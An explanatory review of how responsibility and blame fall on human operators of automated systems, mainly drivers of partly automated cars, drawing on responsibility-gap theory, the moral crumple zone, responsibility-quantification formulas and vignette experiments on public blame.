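# Unfair blame on human operators of automated systems: the gap between assigned and experienced responsibility

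## What drivers are responsible for, what they feel, and what they control

An operator is a person who uses or supervises an automated system and can in principle override it, such as a pilot, a clinician who works with diagnostic software or the driver of a partly automated car. Law, contract or an employer usually makes the operator answerable for what the system does, even though the automation performs most of the task and can leave the operator less attentive than someone who does it by hand. When the system fails, the operator may take the blame for an outcome that nobody in the same position could have prevented. Drivers are the main case because millions of people without special training now supervise a machine at motorway speed.

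On an ordinary motorway drive, a driver might switch on the system that steers and controls the speed, and have nothing to correct for an hour. Then the car reaches roadworks that have shifted the lane. The software follows the old markings and steers towards a barrier at 110 km/h without sounding a warning. The driver is holding the wheel but thinking about the next day's work. The driver sees the barrier, needs a moment to realise that the car is not going to turn, and pulls the wheel about a second, or 30 metres, too late.

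Was the driver responsible? That depends on which of several things the word means.

*Assigned responsibility* is what the law, a contract, a manual or an employer requires the operator to do and answer for. Here the driver had all of it. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* that makers of partly automated cars put legal responsibility on the driver through their terms of use, which require the driver to stay vigilant and ready to take over at any time. *Experienced responsibility*, also called felt or subjective responsibility, is how responsible the operator feels for the task and its outcome. That feeling may have shrunk a good deal after an hour with nothing to do, and it may return in full once the car has hit the barrier, so the driver's answer may depend on when a researcher asks.

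*Ability* is the skill, awareness and time an operator has at a given moment to change the outcome. Beckers and colleagues distinguish it from having the technical means to take over. A driver can nearly always take over in the technical sense, by grabbing the wheel or pressing a button, but ability also requires perceiving the problem, choosing a response and carrying it out in time. The driver on the motorway had the wheel and knew how to use it, but lacked awareness at first, and then time.

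*Causal responsibility* is the operator's actual contribution to the outcome. The car steered at the barrier; the driver contributed a correction that came too late. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, contrast this with what they call role responsibility, which is close to assigned responsibility: a role settles what a person must answer for and leaves open what that person caused. They also put a number on the causal kind. For a system that sorts cases into two classes, such as an alarm, the human share is

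*Resp(X) = H(X | Y) / H(X)*

where X is the person's choice, Y is the system's output and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty that remains about the person's choice once the system's output is known. If the person always does what the alarm indicates, nothing remains and the share is 0. If the choice is independent of the alarm, the share is 1. Suppose an alarm goes off in half of all cases and its user goes along with it nine times in ten, whichever way it points. The share is then about 0.47, and with agreement 99 times in 100 it falls to 0.08.

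The formula only partly suits a crash. It averages over many decisions, so it describes a working arrangement better than a single drive. It also gives high scores to users who act independently of the machine, even if they choose badly. A user who ignored the alarm and tossed a coin would score 1. Still, it makes precise the point that when a system is far more capable than its user, the user's share of the outcome will be small, however large their formal role.

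*Blame* is the judgment that a person deserves to be faulted for an outcome, which Beckers and colleagues call culpability. *Liability* is legal fault or a legal duty to pay. Drivers may be liable for damage that no reasonable person would blame them for, and the public may blame a driver whom no court would convict. Everyday speech and some surveys don't separate the different meanings of responsibility. Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked participants about responsibility in a broad sense that included its legal, causal, moral and role meanings. A high score on such a question shows that participants hold the driver responsible, but it is weaker evidence of which kind of responsibility they mean.

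### Watching the road and waiting for a signal

The standard scale of driving automation comes from SAE, an engineering standards body. Two of its levels matter most here, and they differ in what the driver has to do.

With *partial automation* (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and remains responsible for the driving. With *conditional automation* (Level 3), the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must respond when the system signals. According to Heise's *Autonomous Driving*, this has allowed drivers in Germany to watch a film or read a book in slow motorway traffic. S&P Global (2026), an industry analyst, says the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is active, although the rules differ between countries.

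The signal is a *takeover request*, an instruction to resume control. Drive Pilot, the Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz, gave drivers ten seconds' warning. At the system's top speed of 95 km/h, the car covers about 260 metres in that time, and the driver has to put down the book, look up, work out what is going on and act. That is demanding, but the driver at least knows they have to act.

A *silent failure* is an automation error that comes without warning, so the driver must discover it before correcting it. The car at the roadworks failed silently. Such errors are hard to eliminate because a system can only warn of trouble that its software has registered. If the cameras miss a motorcyclist, the software treats the road as clear and gives no warning. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) built their simulator experiment around silent failures in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate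 Meaningful Human Control*.

Both kinds of failure can occur at either level. Level 2 cars also issue takeover requests, and in the crash stories that Beckers and colleagues wrote for their participants, the car issues a demand to take over immediately. But at Level 2 the driver is responsible for a silent failure, because catching it is the driver's assigned job. A Level 3 driver who was lawfully reading when the car failed to detect a motorcyclist would have broken no duty to watch the road.

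### How common the systems are

Partial automation is now common in new cars. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), estimates that around half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2 systems, up from less than 1% ten years earlier. In China the figure had reached 70.5% of new passenger cars by July 2026, according to an industry ministry official cited in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Britain had the highest share among five large European markets in 2025, at 48%, according to registration figures in JATO's *Self driving tech outpaces policy*. These figures show how many cars have the equipment, not how often drivers switch it on.

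A growing part of this market is sold as Level 2+, a trade name for the most advanced Level 2 systems. Where the law permits, these systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but the driver's duty to supervise stays the same. The IEA found them in 10% of cars sold in China in 2025 and in 6% of those sold in the United States, though S&P Global notes that China forbids hands-free driving at both Level 2+ and Level 3. Computer Weekly's *Road to higher vehicle automation accelerates* reports that the analyst firm Berg Insight counted as many as eight million such cars worldwide that year. The SAE scale does not include Level 2+, so counts depend on how each analyst defines it.

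Carmakers have meanwhile pulled back from conditional (Level 3) automation. At the start of 2026, German buyers could get it only in the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS. Mercedes's Drive Pilot was also the first and only Level 3 system available to American drivers, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Mercedes then left it out of its early 2026 model update. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported in late November that BMW does not offer its own system on the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand, but is continuing development. The weak demand is understandable, since the option cost €6,000 to €7,000, regularly switched itself off, and until recently worked only in good weather on approved German motorways at up to 60 km/h, according to S&P Global.

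China is moving in the opposite direction but has not got far yet. The industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. A pilot fleet of one of them, a version of BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S, had driven more than 150,000 km on designated routes by mid-October 2026. Volkswagen obtained a Level 3 permit in the city of Hefei in October, but it covers road tests, not sales to customers (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). Changan, a Chinese maker, expects mass production in 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Zhao Fei* (2026). Private buyers in late 2026 therefore have almost no new Level 3 cars to choose from.

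The German carmakers have turned from Level 3 to Level 2+ systems. BMW's Motorway Assistant allows hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h, more than twice the top speed of the Level 3 system it sold before. The driver has about as little to do physically as a Level 3 driver had, but must keep watching the road and is responsible for the driving. S&P Global lists liability among the reasons for the shift, along with development cost and regulation.

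### Where duty, feeling and ability come apart

The driver at the roadworks probably felt less responsible than the manual required. George and colleagues link this kind of decline to a weaker *sense of agency*, the feeling of causing an action and its effects. They summarise earlier research which found that this feeling tends to weaken as automation increases, and that people who do not feel they caused an action are less likely to accept moral responsibility for what follows. The driver's duties stay the same during that hour, but the feeling that would normally support them wears off.

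Drivers can also feel responsible for more than they can do. In the simulator, participants rated their own responsibility high after researchers told them to intervene when the automation behaved unsafely. George and colleagues remark that the instruction alone seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible, even where the system's limits may have reduced their ability to act on it. A conscientious driver will accept the blame after a crash. That acceptance is very weak evidence that the blame was fair, though observers may treat it as proof, because someone can sincerely feel responsible for a collision that no one in their position could have avoided. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control. The term fits such a driver whether or not the driver protests.

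Some drivers wrongly believe that the car has relieved them of a duty the law still imposes. George and colleagues note that some companies advertise "autonomous driving" while relying on the driver to step in. Hands-free systems make the mistake easier because Level 2+ and Level 3 look much the same from the driver's seat, with the wheel turning by itself and the driver's hands in their lap. A driver who has confused the two may read messages without feeling that they are doing anything wrong. The bored motorway driver, by contrast, knew the rule for the whole hour. A reminder might help a driver who has stopped feeling the duty, but a driver with a false belief about it needs that belief corrected. If the belief came from an advertisement, it seems odd to blame only the driver.

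George and colleagues conclude from these mismatches that designers and policymakers should close the gap between assigned and experienced responsibility. They call this "essential to prevent unfair attribution of blame" when people and automation share control. They favour meaningful human control as the remedy, which requires that a system respond to relevant human reasons and that its behaviour be traceable to a person who can fairly answer for it.

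Closing that gap would not necessarily have helped the driver at the barrier. Suppose a reminder every five minutes had fully maintained the driver's sense of duty. If the driver had then looked up sooner and turned in time, the reminder would have worked by improving the driver's ability to respond. If the barrier came into view too late for even an alert driver to react, the stronger feeling would only have changed how guilty the driver felt afterwards. Reducing the duty to match the feeling would also close the gap, and Level 3 does roughly this while it is active. This is fairer to the driver, but it means that nobody may be watching when the software misses a motorcyclist.

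Whether blame is fair therefore depends on what the driver was able to do, as well as on what the driver was assigned and felt. For Beckers and colleagues, a key element of culpability is how far the driver was able to act appropriately and avoid the crash when the situation required it. The terms of use and the driver's feelings of responsibility don't establish this ability. It depends partly on time, which researchers can measure in seconds.

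## Theory: when blaming an operator is unfair

We can measure how many seconds the driver at the roadworks had, but to judge blame we also need a standard for how many would have been enough. Moral and legal philosophy provides the outline of one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, name intention, foreseeability and control as the traditional conditions for culpability. People who could not reasonably have predicted or avoided an outcome have a legitimate excuse.

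Drivers rarely intend to crash, so the charge against a supervising driver is normally negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. To establish negligence, an accuser has to show that the driver had control over the outcome, knew or should have known enough to act, and had a reasonable opportunity to do so.

### Control, knowledge and opportunity

Engineers usually say a person controls a machine when the person's actions reliably change what it does. The driver at the roadworks had control in this sense, since the car turned when the driver pulled the wheel. But blaming the driver for the crash is fair only if there was a moment when pulling the wheel would still have kept the car off the barrier and the driver had some reason to pull it.

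Whether someone has a reason to act depends on what they know. The driver knew that supervising the car was their job and probably knew that the software makes mistakes, since a manual can teach both, but did not know that it was making one just then. How far this ignorance excuses them depends on the failure. Roadworks have signs, and a driver who knows that the system follows lane markings should take extra care where the markings are out of date. If the same car swerved on an empty, freshly painted road, even a well-informed driver would have had no reason to expect trouble.

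Whether a driver had an opportunity to prevent a crash depends mostly on time, but whether that opportunity was reasonable also depends on what ordinary people can do. George and colleagues link slower reactions among supervising drivers to underload, in which people who go from driving to watching have too little to do and become less vigilant. This makes the hour before the crash hard to judge, because the driver could have looked up at any moment, yet hardly anyone could have stayed alert throughout. Similarly, a typist can avoid any particular typo, but nobody types all day without making some, so an employer who sacked people for their first typo would be demanding the impossible. If supervision is like that, a lapse at some point in the hour was nearly certain, and it was partly bad luck that it came at the barrier.

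An accuser therefore has to show that an attentive driver of ordinary skill would have prevented the crash. If not, the driver doesn't deserve blame for it, even if they were reading messages at the time. They may still deserve blame for reading messages, which is usually a smaller fault. The accuser also has to show that it was fair to expect attention from this driver at that point. It was fair if the driver had picked up a phone, but that is much less clear if their mind had wandered after an hour of watching a machine drive well.

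### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people may blame the operator before anyone has asked these questions. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls this pattern the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that deforms in a collision. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but Elish argues that the moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. This can happen intentionally or unintentionally.

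One case is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down, as designed, and backup pumps started. Then a relief valve opened and jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it. Valves that should have let backup water through had stayed shut since a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct gauge for the cooling water. They inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded there was too much water, so they switched off the remaining backup pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

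The operators' mistake was real and made the accident much worse. But they acted on wrong information from a control room others had designed, and managers had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe. Newspapers reported the accident as human error. Even the presidential commission, which found systemic problems, wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. The operators were at the controls but lacked the knowledge they needed, largely because of how others had designed and run the plant.

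Air France Flight 447 is a harder case. In 2009, ice blocked the Airbus's airspeed sensors on the way from Rio de Janeiro to France. The autopilot cannot work without airspeed readings, so control passed to the pilots, and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover, but one of the two junior pilots raised it. One pilot pushed his control stick forward while the other pulled back, and neither knew because the sticks gave them no feel of what the other was doing. Eventually the angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors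 froze, killing all 228 people on board.

American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. Still, by Elish's own account, the pilots should at first have had enough knowledge and time to recover. Their excuse, unlike that of the operators at Three Mile Island, has to be that the job had worn away the skill the emergency demanded, or had never built it up. The junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring Airbus systems and had flown little by hand. If that explains the error, the fault lies partly with whoever decided how pilots train. The pilots would still bear some blame, since recovering from a stall is a basic part of flying, but it would be hard to defend the claim that they alone caused the crash.

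The best evidence in Elish's account of how the technology is protected from blame after such an accident is the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover leads to the crash, no certified component has malfunctioned, so only the pilot can be called faulty. American rules also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. Protecting the technology benefits the designers, managers and regulators whose decisions are then overlooked.

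Operators sometimes escape unfair blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the *New York Times* reported a computer mistake. The technicians had no way of seeing that anything was wrong, and the story broke nearly two years after the first overdose, after inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are more likely to form right after a highly publicised accident.

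Three chosen cases cannot show how often operators take blame they don't deserve, and headlines are only indirect evidence of what people think. Calling an operator a moral crumple zone means claiming that the blame is misplaced, and that claim must be justified in each case by applying the conditions of control, knowledge and opportunity.

### When nobody seems to be to blame

It can also happen that no one can fairly be blamed. In 2004 Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a "responsibility gap". He argued that when a machine keeps learning during use, its makers and users cannot predict what it will do, so they lack the knowledge and control needed to be fairly held responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the term covers four separate problems, which can occur even with software that doesn't learn.

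Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say a *culpability gap* opens when avoidable harm occurs and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. For example, the driver had too little time to react, the programmers could not foresee that stretch of road, and the regulator approved the car after sensible tests. In a broader sense, a culpability gap exists whenever blame is not reasonably distributed among the people involved, which includes the moral crumple zone. The narrow kind can lead to the crumple zone because the driver is an easy scapegoat. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing John Danaher, note that the desire for a scapegoat may grow when people find no legitimate target for their moral feelings.

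A *moral accountability gap* exists when people cannot explain their actions to one another. For example, a driver who doesn't know why the car swerved cannot explain it to the roadworker who was injured. A *public accountability gap* exists when officials cannot explain a decision to citizens, for example because they approved a car whose maker keeps its software secret.

An *active responsibility gap* exists when the people who design, use or oversee a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm. This comes closest to the gap between assigned and experienced responsibility, and it covers both the driver misled by an advertisement and the bored driver. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the idea mainly to engineers and managers. Their focus usefully corrects a debate about drivers, because a manager who sees only a product's benefits can do more damage than one drowsy driver.

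### Responsibility no larger than ability

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, adopt a rule for avoiding such mismatches from earlier work by Frank Flemisch and colleagues on cooperation between people and machines. It relates responsibility and ability to authority and control. Authority is what the design and the rules permit the operator to do. Control means actually influencing events, which takes ability, authority and a decision to act. The rule is

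*responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability*

so nobody should answer for more than they are free to decide, or have the power to decide more than they can handle. Those who exert more control should also carry more of the responsibility.

A partly automated car breaks the rule because the driver has complete authority but insufficient ability. The driver can override the software at any time, but their ability to do so varies with attention, traffic and the seconds available, while the terms of use stay the same. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues conclude that people who have final authority but lack the ability to use it are not in a position to act on their responsibility. Their other example is a manager who has the final say on whom to hire but just signs off an algorithm's recommendations.

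Engineers sometimes deliberately break the rule that an operator's authority should not exceed their ability. HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars, let the software take over in emergencies where a driver would react too slowly. The law at the time required that the driver be able to override the software, so the driver kept an authority they were unable to use well.

The rule is hard to apply because responsibility and ability have no common unit, but it does show which of the two exceeds the other when they don't match. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues later connected the same concepts to accountability and meaningful human control in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*.

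### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where people used it to demand that humans keep control of the weapons and moral responsibility for them. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it into a theory with two conditions, tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. At the roadworks, the software responded to painted lines. Following them usually keeps the car safely on the road, which is the driver's reason for following them, but it stopped doing so when the lane moved. However, the condition applies to the car and driver together, so a car with a known weakness can still meet it if the driver is actually able to compensate.

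*Tracing* requires at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can and cannot do, knows that they may have to answer for it, and is able to live up to that role. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci see it as a protection against scapegoating, in which people are blamed without having had a fair capacity to avoid the wrong. It should also prevent impunity, in which no single person has all the capacities that blame requires. In their example, managers and designers could prevent accidents but lack the moral motivation, while drivers have the motivation but lack the skill. The person who meets the requirement may be someone other than the driver. If only an engineer at the manufacturer understood the system's weakness, tracing leads to that engineer.

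Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues thought these conditions too abstract to build from and derived four properties for designers to work with:

- The system has an explicit *moral operational design domain*, which sets out where it can operate and also where it ought to. A hands-free system might work perfectly well outside a school at closing time, and its makers might still decide that nobody should use it there.
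- People and software have *compatible representations* of the situation and of each other's limits. If the driver thinks that the car is steering while the software has left the steering to the driver, nobody is steering.
- The people involved have the *ability and authority* to act on their responsibility, as in Flemisch's rule.
- *Explicit links* connect the system's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Someone who decides to release a feature should know at the time that they are answerable for its effects, and after a crash investigators should be able to find that decision in the records.

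The drive through the roadworks clearly fails on ability, and probably on compatible representations too, since the driver did not realise which lines the software was following. The properties help locate a fault, but they don't specify how much ability is enough, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the boundaries of a moral domain will remain blurred.

A sound theory of control also may not change whom people blame. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes an experiment with 520 participants about a hospital's AI system that misjudged a patient. Whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions affected how much responsibility participants assigned to the IT staff and the hospital board, but made no significant difference for the nurse who operated the system.

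### Putting a number on the operator's share

If meaningful control requires the operator to make some difference to outcomes, it would help to measure how much. This is the aim of Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. Their general measure is the share of uncertainty about the final action that remains once everything the machine sensed, inferred and chose is known. Where the machine only classifies and the operator has the last word, it reduces to the entropy formula for the alarm, which expands to:

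*Resp(X) = (H(X, Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)*

H(X, Y) is the uncertainty about the operator's action and the system's output taken together. (The 2019 paper by Douer and Meyer prints H(X) where H(Y) should stand in the numerator.)

Suppose the system outputs "danger" and "no danger" equally often, so that H(Y) is 1 bit, and the operator agrees with each output 80% of the time. The four combinations of output and action have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which makes H(X, Y) about 1.72 bits. Subtracting H(Y) leaves 0.72 bits. The operator's choices are also evenly split, so H(X) is 1 bit, and dividing by it gives the operator a 0.72 share of the responsibility. With 95% agreement, the share drops to 0.29. Douer and Meyer find that the operator's share is often low even when the operator has major functions, so they call broad policies of keeping "humans in the loop" misleading.

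A low share suggests, but does not prove, that the operator contributed little. An operator can work independently and still score low, just as the coin-tosser supervised uselessly and still scored 1. For example, an operator and a system might each judge 95% of cases correctly, with unrelated errors, while the operator never looks at the system's output. The two would agree in about 90% of cases because both are usually right. The formula counts this agreement regardless of its cause, so the operator's share would be roughly 0.45 even though the operator decided every case alone.

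It also assumes that behaviour stays the same over time, which poorly describes a driver whose attention fades over an hour. Douer and Meyer found that its predictions matched participants' behaviour well in the laboratory, but these were predictions of averages. An operator who agrees with the system 99% of the time, and so has a share of 0.08, may have been decisive on the one occasion that mattered.

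Douer and Meyer discuss an older measure for single events. It gives each participant a score of *1 / (N + 1)*, where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that participant's action made the difference. Turning the wheel earlier would have saved the car with nothing else changed, so N is 0 and the driver scores 1. A programmer who could have made the software recognise the roadworks also scores 1, so the score can't be used to decide which of them should have acted differently.

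Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer two measures of their own for a single past event. The measure for information is

*Resp(x) = D(x, s) / (D(x, s) + D(x, h))*

where x stands for the probabilities that a rational operator would have given to the possible situations, using all the information at hand. The probabilities s rest on the system's information alone, h on the operator's own observations alone, and D is a distance between two sets of probabilities. If x lies three times as far from h as from s, the operator's share is a quarter.

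The measure for the action rates how reasonable the operator's choice was:

*Reasonableness = e^(U(chosen) − U(best))*

U is the expected benefit of an action, given what the operator knew. The best available action scores 1, and an action whose U is one unit lower scores 0.37. Someone has to choose the scale of U, and that choice affects the score. If the same loss counts as two units instead of one, the score drops from 0.37 to 0.14.

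These measures deal with the problem of averages, but both start from the information the operator had. A driver who was reading messages did not know a barrier was coming. Carrying straight on was sensible given that information, so the driver's inaction would score close to 1. Negligence also depends on what people should have known, and that standard has to come from outside the formula.

### Choice, deterrence and doubts about the gaps

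The driver chose to switch the system on despite the manual's warning that it could fail, and so took a foreseeable risk, arguably as a drunk driver does. Drunk drivers cannot react in time either, but hardly anyone accepts this as an excuse, because the fault lies in the earlier decision to drink and drive. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept similar reasoning elsewhere, when they say that a properly trained military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can fairly be held responsible for the civilians it kills.

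The argument justifies blaming some drivers. Someone who switches the system on when already exhausted, on a road that the manual rules out, or a week after the same car steered at the same barrier has knowingly made a bad decision. But many drivers use the system as its maker intends, perhaps because they believe it is safer. Unlike drunk driving, which is wrong even if nothing happens, using a legal feature according to the instructions is not wrong in itself. A driver can also foresee that software will fail somewhere without foreseeing a particular failure in time to do something about it. And agreeing to supervise does not make a driver able to supervise. If the terms of use required drivers to react within a tenth of a second, accepting them would not make it fair to blame a driver who took longer.

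Foreseeability is also a reason to blame manufacturers and regulators, who chose to put the car on the road and usually know more than the driver about how it fails. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that a car company's manager or the chair of a road safety agency can be culpable for allowing a car on public roads if they knew that nobody could sufficiently predict its behaviour. The argument from choice therefore does not justify leaving all the blame with the driver. It is even weaker against pilots and nurses, who often have to use whatever equipment their employer provides.

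A more practical defence of blaming drivers is that it keeps them watching. If drivers knew that the law would excuse inattention, they might pay less attention. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci share the worry that people who can escape blame have less incentive to work for safety. This argument is persuasive for conduct that drivers choose, such as picking up a phone, but less so for lapses they neither choose nor notice. No threat will remove the time a person needs to see a barrier and turn the wheel. Lawmakers can also penalise phone use itself, which deters everyone who does it and not only the few who hit something.

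Manufacturers also respond to incentives, and one that can rely on drivers to take the blame has less reason to design for what drivers can actually do. Even if strict blame saved lives, that would not show that a particular driver deserved it. A country could make drivers liable for damage, and have their insurers pay, without treating the drivers as culprits.

Some philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps exist or matter. *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* divides participants in the debate into those who doubt that the gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who find them worrying. According to *In the loop, out of sync*, the sceptics include Köhler and colleagues, who argue that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. Königs also takes a more optimistic view in *Artificial intelligence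 and responsibility gaps* (2022).

Simpson and Müller accept that gaps in responsibility exist but find them tolerable. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's account of the argument, bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is culpable. Society could accept the same of intelligent machines if engineers made the risk of failure as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people still dispute whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers have for bridges, so the comparison comes close to assuming its conclusion. They also distrust a test that lets engineers judge what is excusable, and note that courts have moved away from relying exclusively on doctors' opinions in medical negligence cases.

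This debate matters little for the driver, because neither position supports blaming a driver who could not have prevented the crash. If Köhler and colleagues are right, somebody was probably negligent, but we still have to find out who, and it may have been the maker. If a particular crash was like the blameless collapse of a bridge, nobody was culpable, including the driver.

### Three ways to close the gap

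When an operator's responsibility exceeds their ability, Flemisch's rule allows either raising the ability or lowering the responsibility. A maker or employer can also try to make the operator feel more responsible.

Raising ability means giving the operator more time, better information or more practice. Suppose the barrier comes into view four seconds before it is too late to turn, and a driver who has supervised for an hour needs five to react. A system that prompts the driver to look back at the road might cut the five seconds to three. The driver could then avoid the crash, so it would be fairer to blame one who ignored the prompt.

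Lowering assigned responsibility doesn't change the five seconds, but the driver no longer has to answer for failures that allow less time. As at Level 3, someone or something else then has to protect the roadworker behind the barrier. In HAVEit's design, a car that could not hand over in time stopped itself safely and waited for the driver to take over. The maker then has to answer for whether the stop works, and a maker can usually meet the conditions of control, knowledge and opportunity more easily than a driver with four seconds.

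Making operators feel more responsible does not alone change the mismatch, because felt responsibility is not part of the rule. Like the reminder every five minutes, this makes blame fairer only if it also shortens the five seconds.

Accepting responsibility may still be admirable. In 2023 Nyholm and Lang, with a co-author, proposed that people involved with opaque medical AI should voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for things they are not, strictly speaking, to blame for. The proposal separates taking responsibility from deserving blame. It also depends on people volunteering, which a driver who feels responsible because of instructions in a manual or a dashboard message has hardly done.

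Feeling responsible can even make the driver's situation worse. Elish warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. A driver who feels wholly responsible for a crash that no driver could have prevented might never ask what the manufacturer knew.

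## Blame experiments: whom observers hold responsible

A fair observer would consider what the driver at the roadworks could have done before deciding how much to blame them. Psychologists use short written stories, called vignettes, to test whether ordinary people do this. Participants read about a crash and rate how responsible each party is, usually from 0 to 100. The researchers write several versions that differ in one or two details, such as whether the driver was looking at a screen, and randomly assign each participant one version. If the groups' average ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the changed details probably caused the difference.

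Vignettes allow a cleaner comparison than real crashes, because no two real crashes differ in only one detail. But vignette readers know that nobody was hurt, and they know only what the researchers chose to tell them.

### Does blame follow ability?

Beckers and colleagues recruited 250 people with driving licences through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and excluded twelve who failed attention checks. In every version of their story, a driver called Robyn is supervising a car that has driven itself successfully for a long time. The car meets a situation it does not know and asks Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to take over, and the car crashes. The five versions differ in what Robyn was doing beforehand:

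- paying full attention to the car and the road
- looking for a podcast on the car's screen for a few seconds
- wondering for a few seconds what to have for dinner
- reading news articles on the screen for a few minutes
- daydreaming about holiday plans.

Participants first rated how aware Robyn would be of the situation and whether Robyn could take control successfully. They then rated the responsibility of Robyn, the car and its manufacturer, each on its own 100-point scale. Because participants had just thought about Robyn's ability, it should have been more likely to affect their ratings of responsibility.

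The analysis links the ratings in a chain of three equations. In simplified form they are

*awareness = a₀ + a₁ × distraction*

*ability = b₀ + b₁ × distraction + b₂ × awareness*

*blame = c₀ + c₁ × distraction + c₂ × awareness + c₃ × ability + c₄ × party*

where "party" is Robyn, the car or the manufacturer, and the researchers estimate the other letters from the answers. If people excuse drivers who are unable to respond, distraction should lower awareness, lower awareness should lower ability, and lower ability should lower blame.

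The data supported the first two links. Participants rated a distracted Robyn about 46 points less aware than an attentive one (a coefficient of −31, given how the researchers coded the scenarios). Each ten-point drop in awareness went with a further 4.5-point drop in ability. Together, the coefficients imply an ability rating of about 75 when Robyn was attentive and about 41 when she was distracted.

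The results did not support the last link, between ability and blame. The coefficient of ability on blame was 0.07, with a 99% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.23. At that estimate, a loss of 34 points of ability would reduce blame by two or three points, and even at the top of the interval by only about eight. A small effect may exist, but blame clearly did not fall as much as ability did. Robyn received more blame when distracted than when attentive, although the interval for that difference only just excluded zero.

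Robyn's baseline score for responsibility was about 78. The car's was 65 points lower and the manufacturer's 56 points lower. Neither received more blame when Robyn was less able to respond. Participants also blamed Robyn about equally for choosing to look at the screen and for a wandering mind.

Most of the reasons participants gave concerned what Robyn had agreed to do. They wrote that Robyn should have supervised the car, had chosen to buy or drive it, and should have known from the manual what it required. A few mentioned that people are easily distracted and slow to react, and they held Robyn less responsible. Participants who pointed to faults in the car's design also held Robyn less responsible and put more of the responsibility on the manufacturer. Others wrote that a car is only a machine and can't be blamed, and they tended to give lower scores to both Robyn and the manufacturer.

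Beckers and colleagues conclude that the public's judgments show a culpability gap. They rely on Flemisch's rule that responsibility should not exceed ability, and plot ratings of responsibility against ratings of ability, with a line marking where the two are equal. But the ratings have no common unit, so a point above the line doesn't show that the blame was excessive. Blame hardly changed when perceived ability did, which is better evidence of a gap.

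Even unchanged blame is not always a mistake. A driver who spends minutes reading the news has caused their own inability, and participants may have blamed Robyn for choosing to read. Unchanged blame is harder to defend in the daydreaming versions, since nobody decides to let their mind wander. However, participants gave similar reasons in both kinds of version, and the researchers doubt whether participants took the difference into account.

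The published summary of the scenarios describes the long daydream as lasting "a few seconds", the same as the short one, although the long spell of reading lasts a few minutes. If participants read that wording, the experiment did not properly test whether a longer lapse of attention attracts more blame.

The story also has no version in which the driver plainly had no chance, and it doesn't give the number of seconds between the request and the crash. The coefficients imply that even the fully attentive Robyn, who had done everything the manual asks, received a score of roughly 70. That looks harsh, but participants also thought this Robyn could probably have coped, so they may have concluded that the failure was careless. The claim in the paper's title that drivers "cannot reasonably avoid" such crashes rests on measurements of real drivers, not on anything the participants read.

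### When the driver and the car both fail

In Robyn's story, the car detected that it needed help and requested it, so a reader could easily conclude that only Robyn had failed. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues wrote stories in which the machine's failure is as clear as the human's.

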